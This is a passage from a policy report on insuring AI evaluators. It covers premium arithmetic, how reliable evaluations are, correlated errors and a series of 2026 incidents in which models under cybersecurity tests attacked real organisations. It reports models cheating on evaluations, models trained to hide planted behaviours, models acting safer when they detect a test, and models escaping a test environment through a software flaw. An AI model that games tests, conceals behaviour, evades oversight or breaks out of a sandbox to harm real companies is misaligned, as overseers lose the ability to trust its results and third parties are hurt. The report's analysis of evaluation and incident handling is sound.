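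British evaluators have a further problem because most of the leading developers are American. Lockton says that most UK policies exclude claims in American and Canadian courts as standard. Firms can usually buy cover for these claims for an extra premium, but with an aggregate limit that includes legal costs.

### From errors to premiums

Without a base rate, an underwriter can build a price from its parts:

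Expected yearly loss = number of assessments × chance of a negligent error in each × chance that an error leads to a paid claim × average payment

A hypothetical evaluator completes 20 assessments a year, and its insurer pays an average of £2 million per successful claim, including the insurer's legal costs but excluding the excess. If 2% of assessments contain a negligent error and 5% of those errors lead to a paid claim, the expected loss is 20 × 0.02 × 0.05 × £2 million, or £40,000 a year. If both rates are 20%, the expected loss is £1.6 million a year.

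| Chance of a negligent error | Chance that an error leads to a paid claim | Expected claims a year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 0.02 | £40,000 |
| 2% | 20% | 0.08 | £160,000 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.2 | £400,000 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.8 | £1.6 million |

These percentages are all invented, but an underwriter would have trouble showing that any of the four rows was wrong.

The premium must exceed the expected loss, because the insurer also has running costs and must hold capital in case of a bad year. If claims normally use up 60% of premiums, the premium would be about £67,000 for the top row and £2.7 million for the bottom row. If the evaluator charges £350,000 for each assessment, its income is £7 million. It could easily afford the lower premium, at 1% of its income, but the higher one would take 38% and probably put it out of business.

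An insurer that copied the engineers' average of 4% would charge £280,000. It would make a very good profit on the figures in the top row and lose more than £1.3 million a year on those in the bottom row.

### What a clean record is worth

Choosing between the rows by counting claims would take a long time. If the evaluator completed 300 assessments, which is fifteen years' work, without a claim, the insurer could be 95% confident only that the true claim rate was below about 1% per assessment. The same limit applies to the success rate of attempts to get past a model's safeguards after 300 have failed.

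That is enough to rule out the bottom row's 4% rate. But a 1% rate would still cost the insurer £400,000 a year, ten times as much as the top row. The insurer would need about 3,000 assessments without a claim to be equally confident that the rate was no higher than the top row's 0.1%.

Late claims weaken the record further. If only 40% of eventual claims have arrived so far, 300 claim-free assessments provide about as much evidence as 120 whose claims have all had time to arrive. The insurer could then be confident only that the rate was below 2.5%, which would cost £1 million a year. The calculation also treats each assessment as a separate test of the evaluator's work. If the evaluator used the same scoring software for all 300, and it has an unnoticed fault, the lack of claims is partly luck and is closer to one test result than to 300.

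Errors in flood risk assessments can stay hidden for just as long. Suppose an assessor reports that a site has a 1 in 200 chance of flooding each year, when the true chance is 1 in 50. The chance of ten years without a flood is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, compared with 95% if the report had been right. Ten dry years are therefore almost no evidence that the assessor was correct. It would take nearly 150 years for the chance of at least one flood to reach 95%.

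Flood insurers can find such errors without waiting. Gauges on many British rivers have recorded water levels for decades. Engineers can run a hydraulic model on a past flood and compare the results with the marks the water left, and the model must be consistent with well-understood physics. Insurers can also pool data from many sites. If 100 sites on unconnected rivers each had a 1 in 50 chance of flooding each year, insurers would expect about 20 floods in ten years, compared with five if the chance were 1 in 200.

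AI insurers have much less evidence on which to base prices. Joerg Proeve, who has worked for several insurers and now advises the industry, argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that underwriters need a proven link from test scores to the frequency of losses, and from there to their cost. Proeve has seen no public demonstration of one. A model's error rate changes with the test set, the evaluator, the model version and the use, whereas a weather station gives every insurer the same reading.

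The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re takes a similar view. In *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, a summary of the broker's 2026 report, Pocock says that AI benchmarking methods will have to change significantly before insurers can rely on them. This matters most to a developer's insurer, because it has to pay when the model does harm. An evaluator's insurer needs less information. It has to know how often evaluators are careless, and how often their carelessness causes a financial loss to someone who can sue.

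### How reliable AI evaluations are

Researchers have begun to measure how trustworthy AI evaluations are. Their results show where errors are likely to come from, but not how often negligent errors occur.

One source of evaluator error is the choice of method. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

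| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR (2026) published the first and last estimates, and R&D World also reported the middle one. METR said it considered none of them a robust measurement. An evaluator who had certified that the model was below a 24-hour threshold would have been right under one rule and wrong under the other two, without making any calculation errors.

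UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for cheating in tests of hacking ability tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, so institute staff read the transcripts before results are published. The institute warns that pressure to work quickly may make this checking difficult for outside evaluators. These findings are useful to insurers because they make it much easier to call an evaluator careless if it skips the checking.

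Even without cheating, results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) explained in March that its time horizons are based on only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that choosing different tasks could often double or halve the estimate.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal. Changing a question from multiple choice to an open answer moved the safety score by about 5 to 20 percentage points on three of the five benchmarks used for this comparison. One model scored 90% on a bias benchmark with the answer options and 99% without them. The two formats needed different scoring methods, so the gap doesn't mean the model itself became safer.

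The scoring method alone could change the conclusions. If Gringras had used keywords instead of an AI judge to identify refusals, four of five exploratory findings would have been created, reversed or exaggerated. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1. The confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.879, so the score could be anything from useless to very good. These benchmarks cover milder problems than hacking or biological weapons, and Gringras did not test whether evaluations of catastrophic risks are as sensitive.

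Researchers can count missed behaviours more easily if they plant them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With ordinary chat access, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58%.

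The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool found more than 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from written descriptions, but helped much less with those learned from example conversations. Tools that examined the models' internals generally did worse than the best tools that only sent prompts to the models, so more access does not necessarily mean fewer misses. A skilled human team, or a stronger AI agent than the small one Sheshadri and colleagues used, would probably have found more.

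The best tool's 42% miss rate is far higher than any error rate in the premium table. The table may still be realistic, because even a competent evaluator using the best available method will miss many behaviours, and missing one is not necessarily negligent. Opaque models make errors more common but also make many of them excusable, which protects the insurer without helping the people the model harms.

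Test awareness has a similar effect. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that frontier models can often distinguish a test from real use, and that some adjust their behaviour and appear less dangerous. Flood engineers don't have this problem because measuring a river doesn't change how it behaves.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) explains the problem theoretically. Suppose a model behaves badly only when it detects a certain feature, which appears in 1 in 10,000 test questions but in 1 in 20 real conversations. If an evaluator asks 1,000 questions, there is about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them contains the feature. The evaluator would then report a clean result even though users would encounter the bad behaviour every day.

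Better tests can reduce this problem. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), models did little better than chance when asked to distinguish the institute's simulated coding sessions from real sessions by its staff. But the institute thought test awareness complicated its results, and it tested only a limited set of situations.

There is less evidence about whether a second team would get the same answer. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) that the most important safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce, because developers withhold the prompts, scoring rules and model versions. Developers have made few promises to change this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework 25% for outside replication, because the framework contains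 no firm commitment to have any evaluation repeated.

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with new tasks and new software, and most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals. This is encouraging, although the intervals were wide and METR did the work both times. METR left out another 19 models, some because they were no longer publicly available. By the time a late claim arrives, it may be impossible to repeat the evaluation.

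### Predictions that researchers checked against real use

The most useful data for an insurer come from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release, then measured how often it did. In total they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

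Most of the predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the method was right 92% of the time about whether the rate would rise or fall. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time.

For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. It did better on the behaviours that changed most, which are the ones an insurer would worry about. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", a form of cheating. Williams and colleagues predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but it occurred in 35.2, or 21 times as many. An insurer that had based its price on the prediction would have charged about a twentieth of what it needed.

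Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that worked differently. They estimate that a perfect copy of the product would have reduced the largest error for GPT-5.4 to a factor of about 2.5. Outside evaluators could use a weaker version of the method with public collections of conversations.

But the method is of little use for estimating the risk of catastrophes. The researchers could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared in at least about 3 of every 100,000 conversations, and one conversation in a hundred million could be enough to help someone make a weapon. The method also measures how often a model misbehaves, but not how much the misbehaviour costs. It is still the closest equivalent AI has to a river gauge for the frequent, smaller harms that most PI claims would probably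 involve.

### One faulty method, many wrong reports

The premium formula gives an average loss, and charging for the average keeps an insurer solvent only if claims are independent. Claims are not independent when errors are correlated, meaning that one mistake in a shared method or tool makes many evaluations wrong at once.

Suppose the evaluator used one faulty method in all 20 of its assessments, and each of the 20 developers has a valid claim for £5 million or more. The insurer could owe £100 million if the policy has a £5 million limit for each claim, but would owe only £5 million, shared among the developers, if that is the aggregate limit. Even with a per-claim limit, the insurer might owe only £5 million if the policy's wording let it treat all the claims as one.

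Correlation between errors can make a year of very large losses much more likely without changing the expected loss. In the top row of the premium table, each assessment has a 0.1% chance of leading to a paid claim. If the errors are independent, the chance of two or more claims in a year is about 1 in 5,000. If the 20 assessments are all right or all wrong together, the chance of 20 claims in a year is 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is £40,000 either way, but in the second case the insurer needs enough capital to pay £40 million.

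An aggregate limit solves this for the insurer at the developers' expense. On the figures in the bottom row, 20 assessments that were either all right or all wrong would have a 4% chance of producing £40 million in claims. A £5 million aggregate limit would reduce the insurer's expected loss from £1.6 million a year to £200,000. If those claims arose, the evaluator and its clients would have to cover the other £35 million.

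The limit applies to one policy, however, and an insurer may have sold several. Ten evaluators with the same faulty tool could cost their insurer £50 million, even if each had an aggregate limit of £5 million. Evaluators do share tools. METR moved its January tests from its own software to Inspect, an open-source framework that UK AISI developed and many evaluators use. Sharing software usually helps, because more people look for faults in it and evaluators can compare results more easily, but a fault that gets through affects all the evaluators who use it at once. The same is true when evaluators use the same AI model to grade answers.

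Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, whom CSIS quotes, says insurers can't afford for one AI provider's mistake to turn into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. He is worried about a popular model failing for all its users. There are far fewer evaluators than users, so the worst case for a PI insurer is much less extreme, but the insurer also collects far fewer premiums to cover it.

An evaluator who uses a tool that most competent colleagues also use is probably not legally negligent if the tool turns out to have a fault that none of them noticed. Insurers are mainly at risk after someone publishes the fault, because evaluators who keep using the tool without correcting it, or who don't tell clients that old reports may be wrong, would find it much harder to defend themselves.

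Insurers may also react to a shared error by charging everyone more. After the Grenfell fire, they did this to construction firms that had little to do with tall buildings. In a survey reported in the Construction Industry Council's *Professional Indemnity Insurance Restrictions Harming Industry* (2021), two thirds of more than 1,000 firms said high-rise housing made up less than 5% of their work, yet a quarter of firms had lost jobs because of insurers' conditions. One badly wrong evaluation of a frontier model could have the same effect on careful evaluators who never used the method that failed.

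### Whether insurers can price the risk anyway

Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thinks the lack of data is a poor reason to call AI uninsurable, because every new risk starts without a record of losses. Testing an AI model is much cheaper than testing a nuclear power station, and insurers already know what a lawsuit costs. They can also use crude indicators, such as a company's size and industry. Cyber insurers have often priced individual policies badly, but cyber insurance is profitable overall.

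Trout's best example comes from nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers with very little data had estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor. A government report put it at once in 20,000 years. The insurers were roughly right. This is good evidence that people with their own money at risk can make sensible guesses, but it is a single success, and reactors changed much more slowly than AI models do.

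The case against goes beyond missing data. According to CSIS, the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied a standard nine-part test of insurability to generative AI in 2025. AI failed three parts: the largest possible loss, the average loss, and how much customers know that insurers don't. An average loss means very little here because the range is so wide. CSIS points out that false statements and similar failures by AI systems have cost as little as 812 Canadian dollars, over an airline's chatbot, and have led to a claim for $110 million.

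These failures matter less for an evaluator's PI policy. The policy limit caps the insurer's loss, so a catastrophe that causes £10 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that causes £10 million. A narrow certificate reduces the variety of claims. The insurer can also find out whether the evaluator was careful without understanding the model. For example, anyone could check whether Model K's evaluators had scored 15 attempts by hand, even though nobody could explain why the model took control of a particular network.

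An aggregate limit also lets the insurer start with a rough price. An insurer charging £500,000 a year for £5 million of cover would break even, before expenses, if it paid the full limit once every ten years. This premium is about 7% of the invented evaluator's income, which is expensive but bearable. If claims came more often, the insurer could raise the price at the next renewal. It couldn't do so with a policy that covered one evaluation for fifteen years, so this longer cover is the hardest to price, although it would be best for claimants.

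The history of cyber insurance suggests that a market can work for insurers without making anyone safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose work CSIS summarises, concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. The insurers set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. By routinely reimbursing ransoms, they may have helped to finance the criminals.

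Proeve illustrates how shallow the checks were with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Insurers asked companies whether they used it, and companies ticked "yes", but half the time they had not set it up properly. Insurers started to check for themselves only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021. An AI insurer would have the same problem if it asked evaluators whether they checked automated scoring by hand. Model K's evaluators certified a check they never did, so they would have ticked "yes".

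Trout agrees that early cyber insurers did badly, but says they have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on a few proven security measures. A PI insurer could similarly ask for the complete logs and scoring sheets from two assessments of its choice each year.

Insurers may prefer not to look for weaknesses in their customers' work, though. Proeve learned at a cyber insurance firm that an insurer might face a claim itself if it finds a weakness in a customer's network and does nothing about it. Customers also worry that an insurer will use what it finds to refuse a claim. Trout describes a related practice in which insurers' lawyers stop investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, in case the findings become evidence of negligence. If PI insurers did this after a faulty evaluation, the evaluator might never learn what had gone wrong and could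 repeat the mistake.

On balance, the optimists are right that insurers could sell a small, capped policy, because misjudging how a frontier model works would not bankrupt them. The sceptics are right that early prices would be mostly guesswork and would do little to reward careful evaluators. Neither side thinks the private market will readily cover catastrophes. Trout accepts that insurers do not want to cover them. A policy that covered them in full would probably need state backing.

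### Data that would narrow the range

An insurer can learn about errors much faster than about claims, because errors are more common. A public body could pick completed assessments at random and have a second evaluator recheck the logs, scoring and reasoning. If 14 rechecks found no negligent error, an error rate of 20% would be very unlikely, because that rate would produce such a result only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). Evaluators could together complete 14 assessments in a few months. If more rechecks showed that the rate was close to 2%, the expected loss in the premium table would be between £40,000 and £160,000, a fourfold range instead of a fortyfold one.

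A recheck finds mistakes in the work but may have the same blind spots. Planted defects like those in *AuditBench* would help reveal them. If most qualified evaluators found a defect and one did not, the insurer would have some evidence about that evaluator's competence. If nobody found it, the insurer would know that the method was weak, but a negligence claim would probably fail.

The chance that an error leads to a paid claim is harder to measure. Measuring it would require insurers to share anonymous records of claims, including those they rejected or settled, and of problems that evaluators reported before anyone claimed. Lockton says that a few such reports can make an engineering firm more attractive to underwriters, because they show that the firm spots problems and knows what its policy requires. Regulators should encourage AI insurers to take the same view, because evaluators will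 otherwise keep quiet about their mistakes.

CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the system that lets American pilots report safety problems confidentially. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require standard incident data instead of waiting for insurers to collect them. To be useful for PI insurance, each record would need to include the model version involved, whether an evaluator had certified it, and whether the certificate covered that kind of harm. Without these details, an insurer could learn how often AI causes damage but not how often an evaluator should have foreseen it.

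Developers could add a comparison of predicted and actual misbehaviour, like the one OpenAI has made. They would need to publish the misses as well as the successes and let an outsider confirm the figures.

Insurers need a different kind of record to estimate their exposure to correlated error. Each evaluator could give its insurer a list of the test sets, scoring software and AI graders used for each certificate, with version numbers. If someone found a fault in any of these, the insurer could work out within a day how many of its customers had used it and how much the insurer might have to pay in claims. Evaluators should already have this information, so collecting it would cost very little.

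## Investigating a suspected evaluator error

When someone finds a fault in a test, or a certified model does something the evaluator had judged unlikely, the evaluator must find out whether its report was wrong and, if so, whether carelessness was the cause. A flood engineer can return to the site, survey the floors, find the tidemark on the walls and run the hydraulic model again. An AI evaluator may be unable to repeat its tests because the developer has already replaced the AI model.

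A series of cybersecurity tests in 2026 shows how such an investigation can go. In each test, AI models that were supposed to attack simulated targets attacked real organisations instead.

### The 2026 testing incidents

Several of the tests took place in simulated networks built by Irregular, a company that assesses models' hacking ability for their developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its models were told they had no internet access, but they did because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. A third broke into a company's application and stopped after identifying the company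 as real.

Other developers then reported similar incidents at Irregular. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that one of its models exploited a real website after a "testing-environment misconfiguration". Meta and Google followed with their own reports, according to statements collected in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had a different cause. OpenAI ran that environment itself, and the models escaped through an unknown software flaw. UK AISI also had an incident, but it had deliberately given the models internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

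| Models tested | Who ran the environment | How they reached real systems | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, in four incidents | Irregular | Internet access left open by mistake | Three organisations in the first three incidents, and others in the fourth |
| OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's | Irregular | Internet access left open by mistake, according to OpenAI and Meta | A website (OpenAI), one company (Meta) and three companies (Google, which says it did them no harm) |
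| OpenAI's, in July | OpenAI | Models exploited a software flaw | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's, in July | UK AISI | Deliberate internet access | Real people and organisations, though UK AISI knows of no harm |

Hugging Face asked OpenAI for the agents' records and $100 million of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public-interest law non-profit, rather than Hugging Face, sued OpenAI over the attack in late September. By then, fifteen states had demanded answers from OpenAI and Alabama had issued a subpoena, but neither step compensates a victim. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* found that neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether any victim of the tests there was considering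 legal action. No payment to a victim of any of these tests seems to have become public.

### Harm from the test and harm from the report

The companies harmed by Irregular's tests had not relied on an evaluator's report, and even a perfectly accurate one would not have protected them, because running the tests caused the harm. In Model K's case, the evaluator's test hurt nobody, but a developer caused harm by relying on a wrong score to release the model.

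One fault could cause both kinds of harm. A model that spends hours attacking a real company may never reach the simulated target, and the evaluator might then record that the model lacks the skill. An investigator who finds that a test reached real systems should therefore also check the test's results.

Different insurance policies might respond to each kind of loss.

| Loss | Policy most likely to respond | Likely dispute |
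|---|---|---|
| A hacked company's own repair costs | Its own cyber policy | Whether its insurer can recover the money from the evaluator or developer |
| The hacked company's claim against the evaluator | The evaluator's cyber liability or technology errors and omissions policy, or its PI policy | Whether running a test counts as a professional service |
| The hacked company's claim against the developer | The developer's cyber liability or technology errors and omissions policy | Whether the developer or the evaluator controlled the test |
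| A claim that the report was wrong | The evaluator's PI policy | Duty of care, negligence and causation |
| The evaluator's cost of repeating the test | Usually none, unless the insurer agrees to pay in order to reduce a claim | Whether the work was necessary |

An AI exclusion could defeat most of these claims. An insurer might also cite exclusions for deliberate or criminal acts, because the evaluator had told the model to attack something. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether companies could be liable under the main US computer-misuse law when an AI agent does the hacking. That law requires intent, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, and the evaluators intended to attack only simulated systems. An evaluator should make sure its policies cover running tests as well as reporting on them.

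The evaluator's public statements can also affect its cover. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes its customers' disclosures as "not materially separate incidents" because they had the same underlying cause. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted by The Record, objected that a shared cause does not make several incidents into one. The distinction could be expensive, because an insurer might cite Irregular's wording to argue that all the victims must share one policy limit.

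### The first few days

The evaluator should first warn people who may be relying on the report. It should tell the developer and the regulator immediately, and then the other permitted readers, which conclusion is in doubt, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. If the doubt concerns a weakness that criminals could use, the public notice should leave out the details until the developer has dealt with it.

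Warning the organisations affected by an evaluator's error is harder than warning people about a flood, because a flood assessor knows the address and a householder can see the water. The two hacked organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found suspicious transcripts, and had identified three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, but was still trying to reach the third organisation on 30 July.

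The evaluator should next notify its insurer, on the same day if possible, because claims-made cover may depend on prompt notice. A flood engineer usually has one site to report, but an AI evaluator should list every certificate that relied on the suspect tool, since each could lead to a claim. PI policies also commonly forbid policyholders to admit liability without the insurer's consent, which might make an evaluator hesitate to warn anyone. A regulator could require policies to allow factual safety warnings without prior approval.

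The evaluator then has to preserve the evidence, including the logs, scoring software, instructions, network settings and the exact version of the AI model. A hydraulic model is a set of files that the engineer's firm can keep, but the developer normally keeps the AI model. A cloud company may hold the test machines, and a third company may be about to retire the model that graded the answers. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that spreading records among parties with different interests can create problems of evidence and liability.

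Irregular wants a framework for sharing transcripts to be set up before anything goes wrong. Evaluators could put one in their contracts, requiring the developer to keep a frozen copy of the tested model for as long as claims are possible and to let an investigator query it. Without that right of access, the evaluator might have to ask the developer for help when the developer is about to sue it.

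Even complete records can be expensive to search. OpenAI searched more than 7 billion logs after the Hugging Face attack, and Fortune (2026) estimated the cost of computing at $4 million to $15 million. The higher figure is well above the £5 million of cover that Inverclyde requires. Some records may also be false. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, some of the transcripts METR examined at OpenAI were unreliable as evidence.

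### Repeating the evaluation

The investigator should first check everything they can without running the model again. In Model K's case, rescoring the old logs would be enough to expose the mistake. The investigator should then repeat the original test, first unchanged and then with the fault corrected.

An AI model's score may change when a test is repeated, whereas a hydraulic model normally gives the same flood level each time an engineer enters the same data. If Model K's true success rate is 30%, a correct repeat on 60 networks has about a 16% chance of producing fewer than 15 successes, which would put it below the 25% threshold. A single repeat below the threshold would therefore be weak evidence that the true rate is below 25%. But a true rate of 30% would produce 6 or fewer successes, as the original test reported, only about once in 5,000 tests, so chance is very unlikely to explain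 that result.

Anthropic could investigate more closely because it had both the transcripts and the models. It restarted the models from chosen points in the saved transcripts and changed the evidence they were given. Stronger evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change Claude Mythos 5's behavior unless that evidence was unambiguous. An outside evaluator could run these tests only with the developer's help.

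These experiments also led Anthropic to correct its first account. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In September it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It had also missed a fourth incident, from January, so it widened its search from 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. Anthropic was right to disclose the first three incidents quickly, but such early findings should be labelled as provisional and checked by someone else. Anthropic has given METR access for an independent investigation.

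### Deciding whether the evaluator was careless

After a flood, investigators can check a river gauge to see whether the water exceeded the design flood. Someone investigating a suspected evaluator error has no comparable measure of whether a hacker was more skilled than the evaluator should have expected, so they have to reconstruct what competent evaluators knew and did at the time of the test.

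Irregular's case that it was unlucky is that the attacks occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are also full of suspicious activity by design. However, Anthropic said that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The rarity of the attacks explains well why nobody spotted them in the logs, but it is a weaker excuse for not doing the much simpler job of checking whether the machines could reach the internet.

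Responsibility may also be shared. Anthropic said that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. A written agreement about who would cut off internet access might have prevented the misunderstanding, and would have made it easier to investigate. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up with its customers.

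The standard of care can change quickly. Legal experts told the Independent Tribune that breaches like these could become easier to call foreseeable if they happen more often. An evaluator that mistakenly left internet access open in January 2026 might be able to show that its competitors were no more careful, but one that did so in December would find this very difficult after a summer of news coverage of such mistakes.

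If the report was careless, the investigator must still ask what the developer would have done with a correct one. In the flood example, the builder would almost certainly have raised the floors, because the planning guidance specified a height for them. An AI developer may have discretion to release a model that exceeds its threshold. To find out what it would have done, the investigator needs the developer's minutes, emails and safety framework from the time, which the evaluator often has no right to see. Developers could avoid much of this argument by recording, before the test begins, what they would do with each possible result.

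### Correcting the certificate

The evaluator can then confirm, correct or withdraw the certificate. If Model K's score was really 30%, the evaluator should withdraw its conclusion that the model was below the threshold, even if no one was negligent. It should leave the old certificate online with a prominent notice, so that people who relied on it can see what changed. It should also recheck other certificates based on the same software.

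In its review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) promised to publish an update if later changes to the report materially affected METR's opinions. It also published an appendix explaining the differences between the two versions of its review. This is good practice, but it depends on METR choosing to do it and being free to publish.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a licensed IVO to send a correction to the government and the developer within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding was "no longer valid". The developer would have seven days to respond, and the IVO another seven to judge the response. The developer would have to send the response and the IVO's judgement to the government within 21 days of receiving the correction. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter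 to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

These deadlines are short enough to be useful, but they run only from when the IVO reaches its decision. The words "no longer valid" also suit cases where the model has changed better than cases where the report was wrong from the start. The IVO would have to explain what new information prompted the correction, but it would not have to list other developers it had assessed with the same faulty method.

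The bill also does not require anyone to publish the correction. A developer must publish a redacted copy of each regular report, but the clause does not mention corrections. The next regular report could be six months away, and publication could take another 30 days, so the public might not learn of a mistake until then. The Under Secretary's rules should require corrections to be published sooner.

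Developers and IVOs would have to keep each report and its supporting materials for at least five years after the assessment, but an English client normally has six years to sue for breach of contract and up to fifteen for negligence. It is also unclear whether the supporting materials include the model. The bill has a better rule for annual compliance audits, which requires developers to keep the reports for as long as a model is deployed plus five years. Applying that rule to IVOs, with an explicit duty to preserve the tested version, would help investigators much more.

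### Losing a licence or paying damages

The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified lacked acceptable protection against catastrophic risks. The IVO could keep its licence only by proving that it had reported the problem and proposed an adequate fix, and that the developer's inaction, not any deficiency in the IVO's own work, was to blame.

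Reasonable skill and care is no defence by itself. An IVO would lose its licence for failing to report a danger that no competent evaluator could have found. An IVO that reported its own mistake might also lose its licence, because it would have admitted a deficiency. The rule could therefore discourage the prompt corrections that the bill requires elsewhere. Congress could fix this by protecting IVOs that quickly correct honest mistakes made despite reasonable care.

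People could also dispute what counts as a failure. The bill defines acceptable protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and for almost any frontier model, reasonable people could disagree about whether its protection meets that standard.

Losing a licence can be a far stronger deterrent than an insured claim. If an IVO makes a profit of $3 million a year and expects to continue for eight years, revocation would cost it $24 million. A $4 million damages claim under a $5 million policy might cost it a $100,000 excess and higher premiums. But revocation would cost the same whether the mistake had caused $4 million of damage or $4 billion, and the victims would receive none of that money. Damages rise with the harm, up to what the evaluator and its insurer can pay, and an evaluator that can show it was careful normally owes nothing.

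Regulators may also avoid using a penalty this severe. If only three IVOs could test for a biological risk, revoking one licence would remove a third of the testing capacity. Gujarat's pollution auditors routinely passed dirty factories even though they could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Milder penalties, such as compulsory rechecks or suspension from one type of test, would be easier to impose. The most sensible approach is probably to combine a licence that regulators can restrict in stages with capped liability to victims.

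### Sharing records of claims and incidents

Many disputes over evaluations would probably end in confidential settlements, because an evaluator wants to protect its reputation and a developer may not want customers to learn that its model was more dangerous than advertised. The insurer that paid would know what happened, but its competitors would not. If six insurers covered evaluators and there were three claims in a year, at least three insurers would see none and might underestimate the risk of covering evaluators.

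Some settlements would be hard to find even in an insurer's records. If OpenAI gave Hugging Face computing power, as Hugging Face asked, the settlement would not appear in a database of cash payments. A useful record would include the value of non-cash help, the investigation costs, and whether the harm came from running the test or from relying on the report. Without that last detail, an insurer might use the Irregular incidents to estimate how often evaluators' conclusions are wrong.

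As a condition of approval, a regulator could prohibit settlements that stop an evaluator or its insurer from filing a confidential record. The parties could still keep the terms private from everyone else. Removing names would not be enough to protect them, because only a few organisations would fit a description such as "biological-risk evaluator in 2026". The body holding the records could let insurers see individual cases under a duty of confidentiality and publish only totals.

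The FRONTIER Act's incident rules would provide part of this. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. From 2028 the Under Secretary would publish anonymous, combined figures in a yearly report to Congress and the President. These figures could show insurers that incidents were becoming more common, but probably not which testing methods caused them. Because the reporting duty falls on developers, an evaluator that discovered a problem first could report it but would not have to.

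Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knew about the summer's incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes IVOs, but Google's behaviour supports the argument. According to Willison, Google knew in July that its model had entered three companies' systems but did not disclose this until a newspaper asked in September. Google said the incidents did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped. Since the next model might not stop, an insurer would want to know about such near misses.

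Mandatory reporting would not have revealed Anthropic's January incident any sooner, because nobody had noticed it. Insurers could help by requiring evaluators, as a condition of cover, to search their logs for unexpected internet access after every hacking test, and by sharing the findings.
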